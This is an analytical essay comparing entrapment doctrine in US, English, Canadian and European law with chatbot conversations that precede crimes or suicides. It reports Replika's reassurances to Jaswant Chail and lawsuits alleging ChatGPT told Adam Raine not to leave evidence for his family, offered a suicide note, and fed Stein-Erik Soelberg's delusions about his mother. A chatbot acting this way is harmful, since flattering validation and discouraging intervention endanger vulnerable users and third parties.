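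The context of the pressure also matters. In *Sherman*, Frankfurter particularly objected to the way the informer combined repeated requests with appeals to a shared struggle with addiction. In *Barraza*, the court told judges and juries to consider earlier dealings between the agent and the suspect, how the suspect responded, how serious the crime was and how hard such crimes are to detect.

Federal juries apply a test much like the objective test when they decide whether agents induced the crime. The Ninth Circuit's *Entrapment* instruction, for example, refers to conduct that creates a substantial risk that "an otherwise innocent person" would offend. The federal approach differs at the next step, where predisposition still defeats the defence.

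A chatbot can present itself as a friend, return to a subject and wrongly assure a user that something is legal, though it cannot hand him cash. It can also falsely tell him that nobody will get hurt. Neither the Code nor *Barraza* mentions that lie, but it would probably count as making a crime unusually attractive.

Owen's case doesn't fit the courts' lists well. Nobody badgered him or promised him anything. The chatbot made him angrier, and revenge is a typical motive for arson, so the *Barraza* principle about unusual motives does not apply. The courts wrote their examples for drug and bribery cases, in which an agent pushes for a transaction. Anyone adapting them for chatbots would have to add the slow building of a grievance.

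### Other legal systems

English judges long held that entrapment was no defence and could only reduce the sentence. It is still no defence, but since the House of Lords decided *R v Looseley* (2001), which remains the leading authority, a judge can *stay* (halt) the case as an abuse of the court's process. Canadian courts also use a stay, while judges in Australia and New Zealand may exclude the evidence.

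The test in *Looseley* is whether the police did more than offer an "unexceptional opportunity" to commit a crime, as an ordinary member of the public might. Lord Nicholls gave the example of plain-clothes officers who hailed a taxi outside its licensed area. The driver picked them up without being lured. The Law Gazette's *Entrapment by undercover police officers* reports that Looseley himself agreed a price with an undercover officer and supplied heroin three times. His conviction stood. In the companion case, officers had supplied a man with cheap cigarettes and repeatedly pressed him for heroin, and the Lords agreed that the trial judge had been entitled to stop the prosecution.

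The English standard compares the agent with other tempters, whereas the Californian one concerns the effect on a person being tempted. The difference could matter for chatbots. Under the English standard, a chatbot might be "unexceptional" if it behaved no worse than a sympathetic friend or an ordinary internet forum, but some forums are terrible, and matching one hardly shows that a chatbot is safe.

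In *R v Mack* (1988), the Supreme Court of Canada described two kinds of entrapment. Police entrap someone if they offer an opportunity to commit a crime without reasonably suspecting that person of criminal activity or acting in a genuine inquiry. Even if they have reasonable suspicion, they entrap the person if they induce the offence. Judges assess inducement partly by asking how the police conduct would have affected an average person, with both strengths and weaknesses, in the accused's position. Mack was a former drug user whom an informer had pursued for about six months despite his refusals, and the court stayed the proceedings.

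*R v Ahmad* (2020) concerned the first kind of entrapment. Police called phone numbers that tipsters had said belonged to drug sellers. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court of Canada held that an officer needs reasonable suspicion before offering to buy, but can form it during the call. One defendant's conviction stood because his replies had supported the tip before the officer made an offer. The other won a stay because the officer made an offer before his replies had supported the tip. This requirement has no obvious equivalent for chatbots, since users normally make the first approach.

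The European Court of Human Rights approaches entrapment through the right to a fair trial. In *Teixeira de Castro v Portugal* (1998), two plain-clothes officers had asked a man with no criminal record to get them heroin, and he had obtained it from someone else. The court found a violation because the officers had not kept to an "essentially passive" investigation and nothing suggested that he would have committed the offence without them. *Bannikova v Russia* (2010), which the applicant lost, set out the inquiry more fully. Judges consider whether the authorities had good reason to suspect the person and whether they applied pressure. The prosecution must disprove incitement unless the claim is wholly improbable.

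Strasbourg judges combine evidence about the person with evidence about the police. Lawyers disagree about how far this departs from *Looseley*. According to the case summary *Police Entrapment is no defence to Criminal Act*, the Lords saw no appreciable difference. In *R. v Ali Syed* (2018), defence counsel argued before the Court of Appeal that European law had since become fundamentally different, but the prosecution denied this.

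### Where the two tests part

The two tests can disagree about someone like Karl, who decided in March to burn the warehouse. Suppose that in April an undercover officer who doesn't know about the plan befriends him. For two months the officer begs Karl to burn the building, says that his own children will lose their home otherwise, and offers $200,000. Karl does it. Under the subjective test he has no defence, because he was ready before the officer arrived. Under the objective test he probably has one, because that much pleading and money might well move someone who had never considered arson.

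Ines, an invented 19-year-old, shows the reverse. She has recently left hospital after a psychotic episode, she trusts new friends completely and she has never thought of setting a fire. The officer remarks once that somebody ought to burn that warehouse down and that it would be a kindness to the neighbourhood. She burns it down that night. She has no defence under the objective test, because one remark would not move an ordinary person. Under the subjective test she was not predisposed, so the result depends on whether the court counts a bare suggestion as inducement. The Second Circuit would, but the Seventh would not.

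| Person and pressure | Subjective test | Objective test | Category if a chatbot had done the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karl, extreme pressure | No defence | Probably entrapment | Enabled or amplified |
| Ines, one mild remark | Entrapment, if the remark counts as inducement | No entrapment | Induced |

The commentary in the Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Entrapment* section, which follows the Model Penal Code closely, gives a similar pair of examples. A long-time drug dealer has a defence if he sells only after an informer makes extraordinary appeals to friendship, but a person who had never thought of dealing has no defence if he sells because an agent offers a high price.

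Justice Clark, dissenting in *Barraza*, thought results like the first were the test's great fault. On his reading of the evidence, Barraza could have been a cynical dealer who hesitated only because he suspected the buyer was an officer, and the new test might free him anyway. Clark proposed convicting the criminal and disciplining the officer separately. Supporters of the objective test doubt that anyone would discipline the officer, and the Hawaii commentary calls acquittal an extreme measure for which nobody has found an effective substitute.

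An investigator of a chatbot incident can easily adopt Clark's separation, concluding both that Karl would have burned the warehouse anyway and that the chatbot's messages were dangerous. The objective test gives the wrong answer about what caused each of these two fires. It is better for judging what might happen to the next user who receives the same messages.

The warehouse is empty because, under both the Code and the Hawaii statute, the defence is unavailable when causing or threatening bodily injury to a third party is an element of the offence. The Code's drafters thought that anyone who could be persuaded to injure another person was too dangerous to release. That danger may justify punishing the person, but it doesn't help determine whether someone else created the intention, so there is no reason to apply the exception to chatbots.

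### Whether the ordinary person shares the target's weaknesses

The result of the objective test for Ines would change if the hypothetical person had also just left hospital after a psychotic episode. This is the hardest problem with the test, and the courts have not solved it.

Courts have good reasons to keep the hypothetical person ordinary. The test is meant to tell police in advance what they may do, and an officer cannot adjust to an illness he doesn't know about. A court that adds enough of the defendant's traits also ends up asking what the defendant would have done, which is the subjective test again. The *Barraza* majority therefore declared the suspect's character and predisposition irrelevant. In the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Martinez* (1984), the defence had asked for an instruction about "a person in defendant's position" instead of a normally law-abiding person,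 and the trial court refused.

But the *Barraza* majority also wanted the conduct judged by its effect on a law-abiding person "situated in the circumstances of the case at hand", and it is hard to see how those circumstances could exclude everything about the defendant. In *Sherman*, for example, the informer asked for help as one recovering addict to another, and a person who had never been addicted would hardly have felt the force of that appeal. Anyone who thinks it was strong pressure, as Frankfurter did, is already assuming that the hypothetical person shares some of Sherman's history. The Model Penal Code's separate defence of duress explicitly takes the defendant's situation into account, since the test is what a person of reasonable firmness "in his situation" could have resisted.

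Justice Richardson's dissent in *Barraza* raised a more basic doubt about whether someone who had broken the law once, or several times, was still "normally law-abiding". He said that the real world of crime contains no hypothetical people. A juror's confusion in *People v. Grant* later supported this doubt. The juror said after the verdict that he thought the defendant had been entrapped, but that the instruction did not cover the man because he had a criminal record. The appeal court held that the wording was not misleading, although it had evidently misled this juror.

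English and Canadian judges take vulnerability into account more readily. Lord Nicholls's example of unacceptable conduct in *Looseley* was an officer who badgers a "vulnerable drug addict" with ever larger offers. 25 Bedford Row's *Private informant entrapment as a form of Abuse of Process* lists, among the relevant circumstances, how far the police induced the crime, given the defendant's situation and vulnerability. The *Mack* factors include whether police exploited a particular weakness, such as addiction or a mental disability. This seems a sensible compromise, because courts then judge the tempter by what he knew or could have seen.

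A claim of vulnerability does not always succeed, however. In the Court of Appeal's *R. v Moore & Anor* (2013), counsel for Mia Moore described her as a poor and vulnerable woman whom undercover officers had "groomed" with cheap cigarettes and wine before one of them asked whether anyone nearby had cocaine. The trial judge found no entrapment, and the appeal judges noted that she had immediately offered to supply it, with a price and a delivery time. In *Syed*, a young man had chatted online for months with an undercover officer about a terrorist attack, and a psychiatric report called him an "easy target for recruitment". The trial judge refused to stop that case too, and the appeal judges saw nothing in the evidence to suggest that the officer had first proposed the weapons the young man asked for. A vulnerable person can still be ready to commit a crime, as both defendants seemed to be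 when the officers made contact.

A court could make the hypothetical person young or lonely, since neither trait means he was ready to commit the crime. Addiction is harder to include in a drug case, because an addict is more susceptible to another addict's plea but may also know a dealer and be willing to share what he buys.

The case for including vulnerable people is stronger for a chatbot than for a police officer. An officer meets one suspect at a time and may have no reason to think the suspect is ill. A company that offers a chatbot to the general public can be certain that some users are ill, very young or in despair, even if it cannot tell which. The log will also show whether the user told the chatbot about his condition. It seems best to apply the test at least twice, once with an ordinary user and once with someone who has the vulnerabilities the real user disclosed. The Code's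 wording suits this better than California's, because it covers anyone not ready to commit the offense, including a person in crisis who has no thought of violence. The average effect in a trial of mostly healthy adults could completely fail to reveal the effect on such a person.

### What makes entrapment wrong

A chatbot's maker might object that the objective test exists to restrain the state and should not be applied to a company. The objection has strong support. According to the Hawaii commentary, entrapped people are no less culpable than other offenders, and if they were, the law would also have to excuse people tempted by private citizens. Stewart argued similarly in *Russell* that because the two situations differ only in who does the tempting, the defence must be about the government's conduct. Gideon Yaffe, a philosopher of law, examined this puzzle about private tempters in *The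 Government Beguiled Me* (2005).

Another philosopher, Gerald Dworkin, gave one account of what is special about the state in *The Serpent Beguiled Me and I Did Eat* (1985). The law forbids an act, and then an official who serves that law tries to get a citizen to commit it. Dworkin found this incoherent, since the state exists partly to discourage the acts it is encouraging. Hill, McLeod and Tanyi later tried to make this objection precise in *What Is the Incoherence Objection to Legal Entrapment?* They think its best version is that the officers pursue contrary ends at the same time, but they argue that this covers every case of entrapment only if law enforcers have an absolute duty never to create crimes. Someone who thinks it is acceptable for a sting to occasionally create a minor crime in order to catch a murderer would deny that they have such a duty.

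None of this transfers neatly to a company, which neither makes criminal law nor prosecutes anyone under it. If a chatbot talks Ines into arson, the wrong must lie elsewhere, most plausibly in what the conversation did to her and to the warehouse owner. Her fragility should also count for more, because a developer who wants to prevent fires has to care about it even if no one could have noticed it in her messages, whereas a rule meant to discipline police can exclude weaknesses that no officer could have detected.

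## What the record of sting prosecutions shows

Both tests are easy to apply to Karl and Ines because they are invented, and we decided what each was ready to do. In real prosecutions the entrapment defence nearly always fails, and it is often hard to tell whether the defendant's predisposition was the reason.

### How often the defence succeeds

For *Rethinking Entrapment*, Colquitt (2004) searched for every American appellate opinion from 2002 that contained the word "entrapment" and found 435. Only 138 involved the entrapment defence, which succeeded in seven of them, or about 5%.

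A count of appeals doesn't measure how often the defence succeeds at trial, because prosecutors generally can't appeal an acquittal and a defendant who convinces a jury never appears in the count. Colquitt notes that it also leaves out people the police never charged, people who took a plea deal, and appeals the court decided on other grounds. Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for trials.

Defendants rarely raise the entrapment defence under either test, according to Hodgen's *Resuscitating the Entrapment Defense* (2021). A defendant who raises it usually has to admit the act, the prosecution may then bring up his past, and if he loses he may forfeit the lighter sentence that federal courts give for accepting responsibility. So even someone the police did entrap might sensibly plead guilty.

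Hodgen concludes that juries probably convict many people who were not predisposed. Some of the cases below make this plausible, but the defence's failure rate alone doesn't show it, since the defence would also fail if police mostly approached willing people. Hodgen reports finding only one case, *Jacobson*, in which a court overturned a jury's finding of predisposition for lack of evidence. Sherman and Hollingsworth won on much the same ground.

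Contrary to a common claim, the entrapment defence has sometimes helped defendants in terrorism cases since September 11, 2001. *How Entrapment Still Matters* (Norris, 2020) shows that entrapment claims have contributed to several full or partial acquittals, hung juries and unexpectedly light sentences, and that prosecutors have dropped charges to avoid facing the defence at a retrial. These outcomes are still exceptions. *Accounting for the (Almost Complete) Failure of the Entrapment Defense* (2019), which draws on 37 interviews with people who knew particular cases well, found that the claims nearly always failed.

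### Counting signs of entrapment

In *Estimating the Prevalence of Entrapment in Post-9/11 Terrorism Cases* (2015), Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk built a database of 580 American terrorism prosecutions, 317 of which involved an informant. They studied the details of those 317 cases rather than the verdicts, coding each case for twenty indicators of potential entrapment, meaning facts or allegations that would support an entrapment defence. They then compared how many indicators different kinds of case had.

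Most of the 317 cases showed signs of entrapment, according to BuzzFeed News' *How The FBI Invents Terror Plots To Catch Wannabe Jihadis*. Cases about specific attack plots had significantly more indicators than the rest. Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk also estimated that about 9% of all jihadi cases, and 5% of those with informants, had probably stopped a genuine threat.

The scores show that facts that could support an entrapment defence are common, but not how many defendants would otherwise have committed no crime. Some indicators rest on allegations that no court has tested, and a count of indicators is not a probability. A man like Karl would presumably score high even though he had settled on his crime before an agent begged him to commit it. Attack plots may score higher partly because a long operation that ends with a fake bomb gives agents more chances to suggest, supply and persuade,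 and leaves more records for a researcher to code. The 5% estimate does address what people would have done without the informant, but it is a judgement made from case files.

A narrower count by the journalist Trevor Aaronson, which BuzzFeed News also cites, covered 158 people charged after FBI stings. In 49 of those cases, about three in ten, an agent provocateur under FBI control had instigated the plot.

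### Human Rights Watch and the government's answer

Human Rights Watch's *Illusion of Justice* (2014) covers far fewer cases from the same wave of prosecutions, but in far more detail. Human Rights Watch and Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute examined 27 prosecutions and interviewed more than 215 people. An informant played a central part in 13 of the investigations. The researchers concluded that the FBI may have made terrorists out of law-abiding people, and that at least eight defendants had shown early signs of mental or intellectual disability.

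Human Rights Watch acknowledges that the 27 cases are not a representative sample. They also lean towards the defence's account, partly because only seven prosecutors agreed to be interviewed, although the researchers asked to interview prosecutors in 22 cases. Human Rights Watch also wrongly says that defendants must disprove predisposition, when federal prosecutors must prove it. The entrapment defence therefore fails even though the formal rule favours the defendant, which makes the record harder to explain.

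The Justice Department's National Security Division answered the researchers' written questions in May 2013. The FBI did not answer, despite eight follow-ups. It has repeatedly denied sending informants into mosques to fish for leads.

Mark White, who prosecuted Barry Bujol, a young convert to Islam in Texas, gave a fuller reply. Bujol's supporters said that an informant posing as an Al-Qaeda operative had pushed him from a defensive idea of jihad towards a violent one. White called this rapport-building and said the informant had to answer Bujol's religious questions or blow his cover. He also asked why Bujol, if he was innocent, would accept things from such a man and "get on a boat".

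The question is fair, but it concerns the end of the operation, when the informant had already had months to influence Bujol. The government had better evidence in Bujol's emails to Anwar al-Awlaki, an alleged Al-Qaeda leader, which the FBI had found more than a year before it placed the informant in Bujol's jail cell. Even these emails are open to argument, because Human Rights Watch describes them as requests for guidance.

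### The Newburgh recordings

James Cromitie was a poor man and petty drug dealer in Newburgh, New York. In June 2008 he met Shahed Hussain, an FBI informant who had spent months at a local mosque trying to start conversations about jihad. According to Hodgen's account of the trial judge's findings, Cromitie ranted about Jews and the American military but backed away whenever Hussain wanted him to act. Hussain offered him a BMW and as much as $250,000. Cromitie once avoided Hussain's calls for six weeks and pretended to be in North Carolina. In April 2009 he lost his job at Walmart, got back in touch and said he was broke. He recruited three more men, and in May they planted fake FBI-made bombs at a synagogue in the Bronx.

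A jury convicted all four defendants, and each received 25 years. Judge Colleen McMahon wrote that the government had created the crime "beyond question", but she let the verdicts stand. She thought the recorded conversations gave the jury enough evidence to find Cromitie predisposed. The only evidence that the other three were predisposed was how quickly they had joined in, and nobody could say for certain when Cromitie had first approached them.

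The Second Circuit upheld the convictions in 2013, but its judges split over Cromitie. Judge Jon Newman wrote for the majority that a predisposition to terrorism could be broader and vaguer than a predisposition to a more specific crime, so Cromitie's talk of harming America could be enough to show it. Chief Judge Dennis Jacobs would have held that Cromitie was entrapped as a matter of law.

The judges disagreed about the definition of predisposition more than about what the recordings contained. The recordings showed that Hussain had offered money, that Cromitie had said hateful things, and that he had stalled for months. They could not settle whether a man who talks like that and keeps failing to act is ready to act, because that depends on how predisposition is defined. Under the rule that the Seventh Circuit adopted a year later in *Mayfield*, where an urge that someone resists does not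 count, Cromitie would have had a much better case.

The recordings also started too late. Hussain did not record his first meetings with Cromitie in the summer of 2008, when, by his account, Cromitie said he wanted to "do something to America". A remark that early could be the best evidence in the case, but it rests on Hussain's account, and he was not careful about who had said what. Human Rights Watch cites testimony in which he admitted telling his FBI handler that one of the defendants had suggested another might be a snitch, when Hussain had suggested it himself.

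Judge McMahon ordered the early release of the three recruits in 2023 and of Cromitie in 2024. She called the United States the real lead conspirator, but the four men's convictions remain.

### The Whitmer juries

In October 2020 the authorities arrested a group of men over a plan to kidnap Gretchen Whitmer, the governor of Michigan. Informants and undercover agents had spent months among them and recorded many hours of conversation. The defendants argued that the government had led them on and that the rest was just talk. Two members of the group, Ty Garbin and Kaleb Franks, pleaded guilty and testified that the plan was real and that nobody had pushed them into it. Such insiders can describe conversations that no informant heard, though both men could hope for lighter sentences.

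In April 2022 a federal jury acquitted Daniel Harris and Brandon Caserta of plotting to kidnap Michigan Governor Gretchen Whitmer, but could not reach a verdict on Adam Fox and Barry Croft. A second jury convicted Fox and Croft that August, and the Sixth Circuit upheld their convictions in 2025. In state court, one jury convicted three men in 2022 of supporting the plot, and another acquitted three others in 2023.

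The acquittals of Harris and Caserta do not show that the jury found entrapment, because jurors give no reasons. They may have thought the government created the plan, or they may have doubted that the two men ever joined it. The recordings proved what the defendants had said, but one jury could not agree on a verdict for Fox and Croft, and another convicted them on largely the same evidence.

Even a complete set of informant recordings can't show what the target would have done without the informant, because the informant was present for all of it. A chat log has the same limitation, since the AI took part in the whole conversation.

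### Who gets approached

In stings like the one that caught Leslie Mayfield, the stash house does not exist. The court records include many people who said yes but leave out those who said no, so they are weak evidence that such stings are a good way to find robbers. Even if the records included the refusals, the acceptance rate would not show how many of those who said yes would have robbed anyone without the offer.

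Suppose that agents approach 100 men with robbery convictions and 60 agree to raid a stash house. Suppose also that, of 100 similar men whom no agent approaches, four raid a real one that year. If the two groups are alike, about 56 of the 60 would not have committed such a robbery that year without the sting. If 55 of the unapproached men had raided a stash house instead of four, nearly all of the 60 would have committed one anyway. The acceptance rate is 60% in both cases, so we can't use it alone to work out how many of the men would have committed a robbery without the sting. We also need a comparison group, which police operations do not produce.

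The choice of targets also affects who looks like a criminal. In the Chicago area, 74 of the 94 people charged in stash-house cases between 2006 and 2013 were Black. Lawyers from a University of Chicago clinic challenged the cases as racial discrimination, partly because the clinic's founder considered entrapment "a non-starter", as Hodgen notes. In 2018 Chief Judge Rubén Castillo refused to dismiss the charges but wrote that these stings should end.

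Terrorism investigators often chose people on much weaker grounds than a robbery record. According to Human Rights Watch, the FBI became interested in Yassin Aref, an imam in Albany, after soldiers in Iraq found his name in a notebook beside a Kurdish word for "brother", which a translator took to mean "commander". It found Rezwan Ferdaus because someone else had acted oddly in a gun shop and the car outside was registered to Ferdaus's family. Both men went to prison, but their convictions do not show that the original suspicion was right.

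Collecting only the chatbot conversations that ended in harm creates a similar bias, because it leaves out all the users who were told the same things and did nothing. The original bias does not carry over, since chatbots do not pick their users.

### What good evidence would look like

The clearest evidence of disposition is something a person did before an informant could have influenced him. After September 11, six men from Portland, Oregon, flew to Asia and tried to get into Afghanistan, allegedly to support the Taliban. The FBI sent in an informant only after most of them had come home, so he did not cause the trip.

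Statements a person made before the sting are much weaker evidence of predisposition. Aziz (2023), who compiled a database of 646 federal terrorism-related cases against Muslims, objects that prosecutors use earlier social media posts to prove predisposition even when an informant developed the plot. Such posts pass the timing rule from *Jacobson*, since the informant can't have prompted them, but holding an offensive opinion is very different from being ready to kill. An old post by Owen about hating his boss would likewise prove little.

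The record of the contact also has to be complete from the first exchange. Undercover FBI agents met Hosam Smadi online. An FBI analyst who watched a video of his first meeting with an agent noticed that the agent was dominating it, and advised the agent to act more like a facilitator than a leader. The agents then encouraged Smadi to choose a target himself, and praised him when he moved towards violence. Someone who saw only the later meetings might well have thought Smadi was in charge.

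A complete record lets an investigator check the order of suggestions, but finding the first mention of the crime is not enough. Mohamad Shnewer, a 19-year-old in New Jersey when an informant befriended him, named the Fort Dix army base as a possible target. Before that, the informant had asked what they should do about the war in Chechnya. Shnewer proposed prayer, and the informant asked whether they should *only* pray. When Shnewer proposed charity, the informant rejected that too. A search for "Fort Dix" would find Shnewer's suggestion of a target but miss the two peaceful answers he gave first.

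Reluctance is most useful when we can tell what it was about. Fear of arrest doesn't explain the reluctance of Smadi, who kept telling the agents that he did not want to hurt innocent people, or of Shawahar Siraj, who was accused of plotting to bomb a New York subway station and said that he would first have to ask his mother. The other party's response also matters. Adel Daoud, a teenager near Chicago, began to doubt whether an attack was religiously permitted after his father and the leader of his mosque told him to stop talking about jihad. He asked an undercover FBI employee whether a sheikh could issue a ruling on it. The employee said no and kept planning the attack with him.

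## What court cases about chatbots show so far

A user encouraged by a commercial chatbot can't argue entrapment as Adel Daoud could, because the company is not an agent of the state, whereas the person who kept planning an attack with Daoud worked for the FBI. The defense could become available if police asked the company to keep a suspect talking, since even a private citizen counts as a government agent when acting as an informer. Nobody seems to have alleged this about a commercial chatbot.

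### The user as defendant

A chatbot's encouragement may still affect the sentence, because the judge has to decide how blameworthy the user was. The best-documented example is the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who was 19 when police arrested him in the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he was there to kill the Queen. He pleaded guilty to three offences, so no jury heard the case. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) sets out the evidence in unusual detail, including Chail's conversations with "Sarai", a chatbot companion he had created on Replika.

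| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| February to April | Chail applies to the armed forces and the Ministry of Defence Police, partly to get closer to the royal family |
| September | He searches online for the royal family's Christmas plans |
| 9 November | He buys the crossbow |
| 2 December | He joins Replika |
| 5 December | He tells Sarai that he is an assassin and asks whether she still loves him |
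| 11 December | He says he will probably die; Sarai replies that his purpose is to live |
| 22 December | He asks whether he could act earlier than planned; Sarai reassures him that this would be all right |
| 24 December | He says he will die the next day; Sarai says she would never let that happen, but agrees that they would be united in death |
| 25 December | He gives himself up to a police officer in the castle grounds |

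Chail gave several dates for the start of his plan. In a farewell email he traced it back to his schooldays, but Hilliard accepted that he might have rewritten parts of that journal to fit a story. He told the prosecution's psychiatrist that he conceived the plan in early 2021, and told another psychiatrist that he had planned for two or three months. Hilliard accepted the early 2021 date, which fitted the job applications. Replika did not induce this crime, because even the shortest account puts the start of the plan in September or October, before Chail first exchanged messages with Sarai.

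The chatbot, Sarai, may well have amplified Chail's intent. Dr Brown, who was treating Chail, thought his loneliness and depression made him particularly vulnerable to the encouragement the chatbot appeared to have given. Professor Blackwood, the prosecution's expert, disagreed with Brown about whether Chail was psychotic, but also thought the supportive replies may have reinforced Chail's intentions. Chail said that being united with Sarai after death was quite a big motive. Even that motive is hard to attribute entirely to the app, because he had heard a female voice since childhood and believed that the voice and Sarai were the same person.

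Sarai's messages also seem to have helped stop Chail. He told police that, while hiding in the grounds, he remembered a message from Sarai saying that his purpose was to live. Hilliard accepted that this was why Chail abandoned the plan. An account of the chatbot's influence that covered only the encouraging messages would therefore be incomplete.

Hilliard sentenced Chail to nine years' custody, to begin in hospital. He reduced each term by about a sixth for mental disorder and made no separate reduction for the chatbot, Sarai. The chatbot affected the sentence indirectly, because Chail's belief that he could reach a real being through the app was part of the evidence that he had become psychotic.

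Hilliard's reasoning comes close to the subjective test, although entrapment was not an issue in the case. He found that the idea of killing the Queen "was not itself a product of mental illness" because it came before the psychosis, which he thought began no earlier than September. He used the onset of psychosis as the dividing line, not the first message to Replika. Both dividing lines give the same answer in this case, but they would give different answers for someone who became ill, then met a chatbot and only then thought of violence.

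### The company as defendant

Most of the cases are civil suits in which the company is the defendant. Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in California in April 2025. His parents are suing OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their law firm, Edelson PC, sets out their case in the *First Amended Complaint*, and everything in it is an allegation.

According to his family, Adam started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for homework, and asked it about universities and careers. By late autumn he was telling it that knowing he could end his life was "calming". ChatGPT replied that many anxious people find solace in imagining an "escape hatch". When he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it answered that his brother had met only the version of him that Adam let him see. He later wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plan where someone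 would find it and stop him, and ChatGPT urged him not to leave it there. Five days before his death, it told him that he did not owe anyone survival and offered to draft a suicide note. The family says ChatGPT gave him practical help in his final conversation with it.

OpenAI answered the Raine family's complaint in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company argued a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. It said Adam had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts "for several years before he ever used ChatGPT", and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had described repeatedly reaching out to people in his life, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). PC Gamer quotes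 the company blaming his "misuse" of the product.

In the terms used for Karl and Owen, the family describes harm that was between induced and amplified, and enabled at the end, while OpenAI describes a disposition that existed long before. Civil liability law does not require a jury to choose between these descriptions.

In California, a jury asks whether the defendant's conduct was a *substantial factor* in the harm, meaning that a reasonable person would think it had contributed and that its part was more than remote or trivial. Conduct normally fails this test if the same harm would have happened without it. The conduct does not have to be the only cause, so Adam's earlier thoughts and ChatGPT's messages could both have been substantial factors in his death.

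OpenAI's evidence about the earlier years is therefore relevant, because it makes it more likely that Adam would have died without ChatGPT, but it can't decide the case alone. If he had lived with suicidal thoughts for several years, those thoughts alone don't explain why he died in April 2025. The chatbot is one of several possible explanations. In *Sherman*, the Supreme Court similarly distinguished an addict's urge from readiness to commit the crime.

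Under the eggshell-skull rule, a defendant who wrongfully injures an unusually fragile person can't escape liability by showing that a sturdier person would have been fine. The rule protects vulnerable people more than the objective test of entrapment does, because a court applying that test may ignore the target's weaknesses entirely. But the rule covers how much harm the defendant is liable for, and the plaintiff still has to show that the defendant did something wrong.

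A related rule, which closely fits amplified harm, says that a defendant who makes an existing condition worse pays only for the worsening. A jury can apply this to months of deepened depression, but it is much harder to apply to a death, which can't be divided into the part that was coming anyway and the part the defendant added.

A *superseding cause* is a later event so independent or unforeseeable that the earlier wrongdoer is no longer legally responsible. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as one because they consider it the person's own free act. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), the California Court of Appeal recognised exceptions. Someone who deliberately caused serious mental distress could be liable for a suicide that followed, and someone who was only negligent could be liable if they had caused an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide.

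OpenAI's lawyers could also draw on *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). The parents of a young man who had killed himself sued the pastors who had counselled him, and the Supreme Court of California held that counsellors who weren't therapists had no duty to refer him to a professional. That precedent would help OpenAI if the Raines complained only that ChatGPT failed to step in, but it would help much less against a claim that ChatGPT talked Adam out of letting his family find out.

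A later act usually does not break the chain of causation if it causes the kind of harm that made the defendant's conduct risky. Only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the details. This makes the misuse argument awkward for OpenAI. Its usage policies forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, which suggests that the company foresaw such use.

The 100 referrals also support both sides. They are good evidence that ChatGPT often gave the right advice, and a jury might conclude that no design could have saved Adam. But each referral presumably followed a message that looked dangerous, which suggests that the danger was easy to detect. The count also doesn't show whether ChatGPT's next message supported the referral or undercut it. The family alleges that by April Adam was having more than 300 chats a day, so ChatGPT could have sent many messages of both kinds.

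The family blames ChatGPT's design, including its memory of personal details, its human-like manner and its sycophancy. They also cite two changes to OpenAI's instructions for its models. In May 2024, they say, OpenAI stopped telling its models to refuse outright to discuss self-harm and instead told them to give users space to feel heard and never to quit the conversation. In February 2025, it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instead told the model to "take extra care in risky situations".

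Adam's family says that after the second change, his use rose from a few dozen chats a day to more than 300, and his messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. The timing suggests the change may have contributed, but he might also have written more if his depression was deepening for other reasons. One user's history isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. OpenAI could check whether messages about self-harm rose among similar users after the change, which would be far more informative than Adam's log.

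### One user and two deaths

Two lawsuits over Stein-Erik Soelberg's conversations with ChatGPT raise the question of whether the chatbot created his intent. Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut in August 2025. Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in a California state court that December. The estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at his mother (Fortune, 2025). Soelberg's estate later sued in federal court over his suicide.

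OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the second case, arguing that the first covered the same ground. He refused in April 2026. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), he reasoned that the two cases could have different outcomes, partly because a claim of failure to warn depends on which risks the company knew about, and the risk of a user harming others differs from the risk of him harming himself. The ruling was procedural, and Seeborg did not decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to either death.

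His distinction is useful beyond procedure because one conversation can induce one harm and amplify another. Soelberg might have had suicidal thoughts for years and never thought of hurting his mother, or the reverse, so an investigator should assess his disposition towards each act separately. The legal rule about fragile victims helps Soelberg's estate because he was the fragile person, but it does little for his mother's estate because her own vulnerability was not what exposed her to harm. Her lawyers will have to rely more on showing that violence by a deluded user was foreseeable.

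The state allegation that ChatGPT helped direct the delusions at a particular person is also more specific than a claim that it made him worse. If the full log showed that his suspicions were vague until ChatGPT directed them at his mother, that would be evidence of induced harm, even if he had been ill for years. If he named her first and ChatGPT agreed, that would look more like amplification.

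### The coordinated California cases

Adams's estate and the Raines are now part of a larger proceeding in San Francisco, JCCP 5431. On 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated 12 suits against OpenAI and paused them until a single judge could take charge (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). Coordination lets one judge manage the evidence and the common legal questions, but it is not a ruling on who is right. OpenAI supported it, while the Raines and the bank acting for Adams's estate opposed it.

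The proceeding has grown quickly. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that, at a July hearing, the plaintiffs' lawyers expected about two dozen suits to become 50 or more. On 1 December, 33 suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

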